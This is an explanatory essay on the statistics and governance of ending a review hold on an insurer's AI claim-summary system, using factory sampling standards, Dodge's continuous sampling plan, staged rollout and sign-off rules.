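A good version could produce 296 sound summaries by the end of the first afternoon, but all of them would come from one day's claims. That day might include none of the long hospital bills that arrive at the end of the month. The calculation assumes that each summary is an independent draw from the traffic the system will handle later, and summaries from a single day don't meet that assumption.

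The insurer should therefore also set a minimum duration. Ten working days would include each weekday twice, and the insurer could schedule them to include the end of a month. The version passes if its score is at least 20 at the end of that period. Waiting until then can't raise the risk of a false pass, and a version that looked good on the second day can still fail because of a burst of errors on the eighth. Reviewers can supplement the live sample with stored requests to cover rare conditions, such as a storm.

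### Why a change restarts the count

Usama and Qadir's experiments suggest that engineers who fix one more fault on the ninth day shouldn't still count the nine days of evidence. The researchers gave language models narrow training updates, such as adapting a model to medical questions or teaching it a new policy, and measured which answers changed on mostly multiple-choice questions. Only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were on the subject the update was meant to affect.

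Most of this did not show up in average scores. For the medical and legal updates of the two main models, accuracy outside the intended subject moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, although 7% to 13% of those answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the same way, a repair for injury claims could spoil some windscreen claims and fix others, leaving the overall accuracy unchanged.

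Engineers can limit an update's unintended changes by also training the updated model to reproduce the old version's answers to ordinary requests. This reduced such changes by a factor of three to seven for several kinds of update. If the outputs are simple decisions, engineers can measure the remaining changes without human reviewers. Free text is harder to compare because even an unmodified model's responses can vary. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of such a model's responses.

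The count should restart after any change that could affect outputs, including an edited prompt, a new model from the supplier or a different set of reference documents. Restarting doesn't remove every risk, because each new version gets another chance to pass by luck. If ten successive versions all have a true rate of 2%, and each has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The insurer can prevent this by doubling the required score each time, to 40 for the first version, 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on. The chances of a false pass then add up to at most

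1/40 + 1/80 + 1/160 + … = 1/20.

Each doubling costs about 68 more sound summaries, the same as one serious error.

### Controlled shipping

For decades, factories have had to decide when to end similar holds, and their rules are the closest detailed precedent. In controlled shipping, a supplier that has delivered bad parts keeps producing, but every part gets an extra inspection before it leaves for the customer. Nexteer, a maker of car parts, sets out this process for its suppliers in its *Supplier Containment Instruction* (2022).

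At Level I, the supplier adds an inspection separate from normal production. At Level II, an outside company also inspects the parts, normally away from the supplier's premises, and the supplier pays. Nexteer chooses the level based on factors including how severe and long-lasting the problem is, whether it has recurred, and whether earlier containment worked. The notice that starts Level II includes the exit criteria.

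To leave, the supplier must provide a chart showing no defects over the containment period and evidence that it has identified and verified the root cause. It must also update its production documents and apply to Nexteer, whose quality engineer decides whether the supplier has met the criteria. A supplier that leaves Level II may have to remain at Level I. For ordinary containment, Nexteer recommends at least three shifts' worth of corrected parts at normal volume. For new parts, the period is at least 90 production days, and a defect found in a pilot run restarts it.

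Requiring zero defects makes sense for a part that either fits or doesn't. The insurer's bar allows 40 serious errors a day, so the insurer would have to require zero cases of the fault that caused the hold, such as confusing the repair cost with the payout, and set a maximum rate for all other errors.

The demand for a verified cause is worth copying where possible. A low error rate over two weeks may depend on the claims that arrived in those weeks, but someone who knows the cause of the errors can judge whether it could return. Engineers can verify a suspected cause by reintroducing it, checking that the old errors reappear, and removing it again. With a language model, they may learn only that the errors came with an update, not why. The insurer then has only the statistics to rely on, and should ask for a longer run and closer checks afterwards.

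### Switching rules

Inspectors who sample batches of goods follow rules for switching between stricter and looser inspection. The table compares the rules in a US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, with those in the international standard ISO 2859-1, as given in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

| Switch | MIL-STD-1916 | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | In continuous sampling, two faulty units within a set number of inspections | Two refused batches among five or fewer in a row |
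| Tightened to normal | The supplier has corrected the cause, and inspectors have accepted five batches in a row | Five accepted batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Ten accepted batches in a row, steady production, a satisfactory quality system and the government's consent | A "switching score" of at least 30, earned through good results |
| Reduced to normal | One refused batch, irregular production or an unsatisfactory quality system | One refused batch |
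| Stopping | The government may refuse all further product after a long period of tightened inspection | Five refused batches during tightened inspection |

Under both standards, a supplier loses trust faster than it regains it. One refused batch ends reduced inspection, while returning from tightened to normal inspection takes five good batches. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (January 2026 edition) adds a further step for trusted suppliers, in which inspectors skip some batches. It also limits each series of batches to one producer and one production process, which supports restarting the count of good batches for each new version of an AI system.

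The insurer could treat each day as a batch and accept it if reviewers find at most 10 serious errors in 500 summaries. The hold could end after five accepted days in a row, and the insurer could give up on the version after five refused days in total. If reviewers made no mistakes, a version as good as the previous one would pass about 90% of the time, one with a serious error rate of exactly 2% about 29% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% about once in 10,000 attempts.

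The 2,500-summary plan passes a version with a 1.6% error rate only 41% of the time. The factory rule passes it much more often, but is also more likely to accept a version right at the bar. It may suit the insurer better if the insurer sees little difference between 1.6% and 2% but a large one between 2% and 3%. The rule needs adjusting for errors that reviewers miss. If they catch only 70%, a version at 3% passes 18% of the time, so the insurer should lower the daily limit to 7.

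### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a sampling plan for goods that, like an AI system's outputs, arrive one after another rather than in natural batches. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) gives the rules and formulas.

1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a randomly chosen fraction *f*. As soon as an inspected item is faulty, go back to inspecting everything.

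Inspectors replace each faulty item they find with a good one. If a share *p* of items is faulty, full inspection lasts for *u* items on average, where *u* is the expected wait for an error-free run given earlier. Sampling then lasts for *v* = 1 / (*f* × *p*) items. Dividing the number of items inspected by the number produced gives the share inspected:

*F* = (*u* + *f* × *v*) / (*u* + *v*) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)ⁱ).

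A faulty item reaches a customer only if nobody inspects it, so the faulty share of what customers receive is *p* × (1 − *F*).

The table uses *i* = 100 and *f* = 0.1. The last two columns show the same plan with reviewers who catch 70% of faults.

| True fault rate | Inspected | Faults passed | Inspected, 70% catch rate | Faults passed, 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% | 18% | 0.9% |
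| 2% | 46% | 1.1% | 31% | 1.6% |
| 6% | 98% | 0.1% | 89% | 2.3% |

With perfect inspection, the plan corrects itself. When quality falls, inspectors soon find a fault and rarely complete the run of 100 fault-free items that would let them return to sampling. In the long run, at most about 1.1% of the items customers receive are faulty, whatever the true fault rate. This maximum occurs when the true rate is near 2%. For an AI system, the plan switches automatically between holding outputs until they are reviewed and releasing them live with sampled checks.

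The guarantee depends on reviewers finding every fault in what they inspect. If they catch only 70%, a version with a 6% fault rate passes 2.3% faulty outputs, about 20 times as many as with perfect inspection and more than the insurer's bar allows. Missed faults reach claimants and also make the runs of 100 look clean, so full inspection ends too soon. ASTM includes a procedure for factories where a second inspector finds defects in items the first has passed.

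Dodge also assumed that the process is in "statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as every item having the same probability of a fault, independent of the other items. AI outputs often break this assumption because one unreadable form or badly worded policy can cause the same error in many claims on the same day.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that some limit on faults remains without this assumption. Hryniewicz gives the limit as

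(1 − *f*) / (1 + *i* × *f*),

which is 8.2% for the plan in the table, against 1.1% with statistical control. The worst case is easy to follow. Items are perfect during full inspection, so it ends after exactly 100. Then every item is faulty, and inspectors, who check one in ten, find a fault after ten items on average. By then nine faulty items have gone out, which is 9 in every 110.

Hryniewicz cites a description that attributes this pattern to an "evil demon" that knows when inspectors are sampling. An insurer is unlikely to face anything so extreme, but a sudden burst of errors during the sampling phase would have a similar effect for a while. Derman and colleagues proposed a remedy that suits AI systems well. When a sampled item is faulty, inspectors also check or reject the whole group it came from. For the insurer, this could mean recalling the summaries written around the same time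 as a faulty one.

The insurer would have trouble staffing the original plan. Its ten reviewers can read 30% of the traffic, but the plan requires more than that on average once the true error rate exceeds about 1.3%. At a 1% error rate, sampling would last only about 1,000 claims, or half a day, before an error triggered a return to full inspection. In a later version by Dodge and Torrey, sampling continues after one error, and full inspection resumes only if another follows soon.

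### Returning in steps

A version that has passed every test can still fail in live service. A held chatbot, for instance, has never had to continue a conversation from its own earlier replies. Returning the version to service in steps limits how many people are affected by such a fault.

1. The repaired version passes its test in a review-only hold.
2. It serves 200 claims a day, and reviewers approve each summary before release.
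3. It serves the same 200 claims directly, and reviewers read all the summaries afterwards.
4. It serves 1,000 claims, then all 2,000, while reviewers check 400 a day.

If the true rate were still 6%, the third step would expose claimants to about 12 serious errors a day, compared with 120 after a full return. The insurer should write the conditions for moving back as carefully as those for moving forward. The earlier trigger for a hold, 15 serious errors in a daily sample of 400, could also put the system back on hold immediately. The previous version must stay ready to serve until the last step has been in place for some weeks.

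Jarmak recommends widening an AI agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, without counting evidence from one class towards another. An agent's success in updating customers' addresses isn't evidence that it can handle payments. For the insurer, a good record on windscreen claims shouldn't shorten the steps for injury claims.

Qin and colleagues tested formal rules of this kind on simulated robot arms. Each new version of a skill received scores between 0 and 1 for whether the rest of the software could still call it (usual minimum 0.95), whether existing safety policies covered it (0.90), how it behaved (0.85), and whether the robot could recover if it failed (0.80). Versions that passed went through isolated tests and shadow deployment, and the software activated them only if their behaviour in shadow stayed close enough to the current version's. If monitoring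 later found a problem, the software could restrict the new version, restore the previous one, or return the new one to shadow deployment for further study. Returning it to shadow deployment resembles a review-only hold, but without human reviewers.

Qin and colleagues compared these rules with immediate replacement over six rounds of upgrades, repeated 15 times with different random conditions. In the last round, the average rate of unsafe activations was 60% with immediate replacement and zero with the staged rules. Robots completed 72.9% of tasks with immediate replacement and 67.4% with the staged rules, a difference that could be due to chance. With no upgrades, they completed 65.5%.

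The initial score checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. According to the paper, later stages caught the other six faulty versions. Lowering all the minimum scores by 10% halved the share of faulty versions blocked at the start, but there were still no unsafe activations, which suggests that the later stages matter more than the exact minimum scores. Restoring the previous version worked in only about 80% of attempts, so an organisation shouldn't count on returning to the hold quickly.

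These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers planted the faults themselves, in categories that the scores were designed to detect. In another experiment, the rules blocked every faulty version at three levels of strictness, but they also made a second kind of mistake 54% to 64% of the time. The paper's description of this figure suggests that it is the share of good versions rejected, though the paper's definition conflicts with that. If the description is right, the rules were safe partly because they rejected most improvements. The experiments also didn't measure how often a demoted version later returned successfully, which is what an organisation most needs to know about a hold.

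### Who may lift the hold

Nexteer has the customer's engineer, rather than the supplier who made the repair, decide when to end a hold. The insurer can copy this by having the manager responsible for payments sign the release after someone outside the engineering team has checked the evidence. Engineers can apply for the hold to end, as suppliers do. The signed record should name the exact version, the sample, the catch rate the insurer used to correct it, and any criterion the version did not meet.

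Pressure to lift a hold early will usually come as a claim that a certain error isn't serious, that an unusual Monday shouldn't count, or that the last three days look good enough, rather than as an open request to ignore the bar. Some of these claims may be right. The insurer can consider them without biasing the test if it applies any new definition only to summaries that reviewers have not yet read.

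Sometimes it is better to lift a hold before the system meets the bar. Suppose the previous version can't run, so all 2,000 claims wait, and the repaired version's serious error rate has reached 3%. At the earlier prices, its 60 serious errors would cost $30,000 a day, while the hold costs $33,000 on its first day and more each day after that. The manager could reasonably release the version, but should record the release as a temporary exception, with a reason and an end date. If the insurer records a pass, people will later treat 3% as normal.

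The opposite danger is a hold that nobody ends. The person who signs the release may be blamed for the next wrong payment but seldom for another week of slow payments, and reviewers and engineers get used to the arrangement. Hryniewicz describes a variant of Dodge's factory plan, proposed by Belyaev in 1975, in which each fault found during full inspection adds to the number of good items still required. If *i* × *p* is 1 or more, inspection eventually becomes permanent. With *i* = 50, this happens to any version that errs in 2% of outputs or more. The rule protects customers, but someone has to pay for full inspection indefinitely.

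Factory standards therefore also include rules for when to give up. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, the government may stop accepting a product until the supplier has removed the cause of the faults, after which inspection restarts at the tightened stage. The insurer could set a limit of three failed repairs or 30 working days, by which time ten reviewers would have cost $90,000. The manager then has to choose between withdrawing the version for good, replacing it with another system, and approving a new hold with a new budget and a stated reason to expect a different result.
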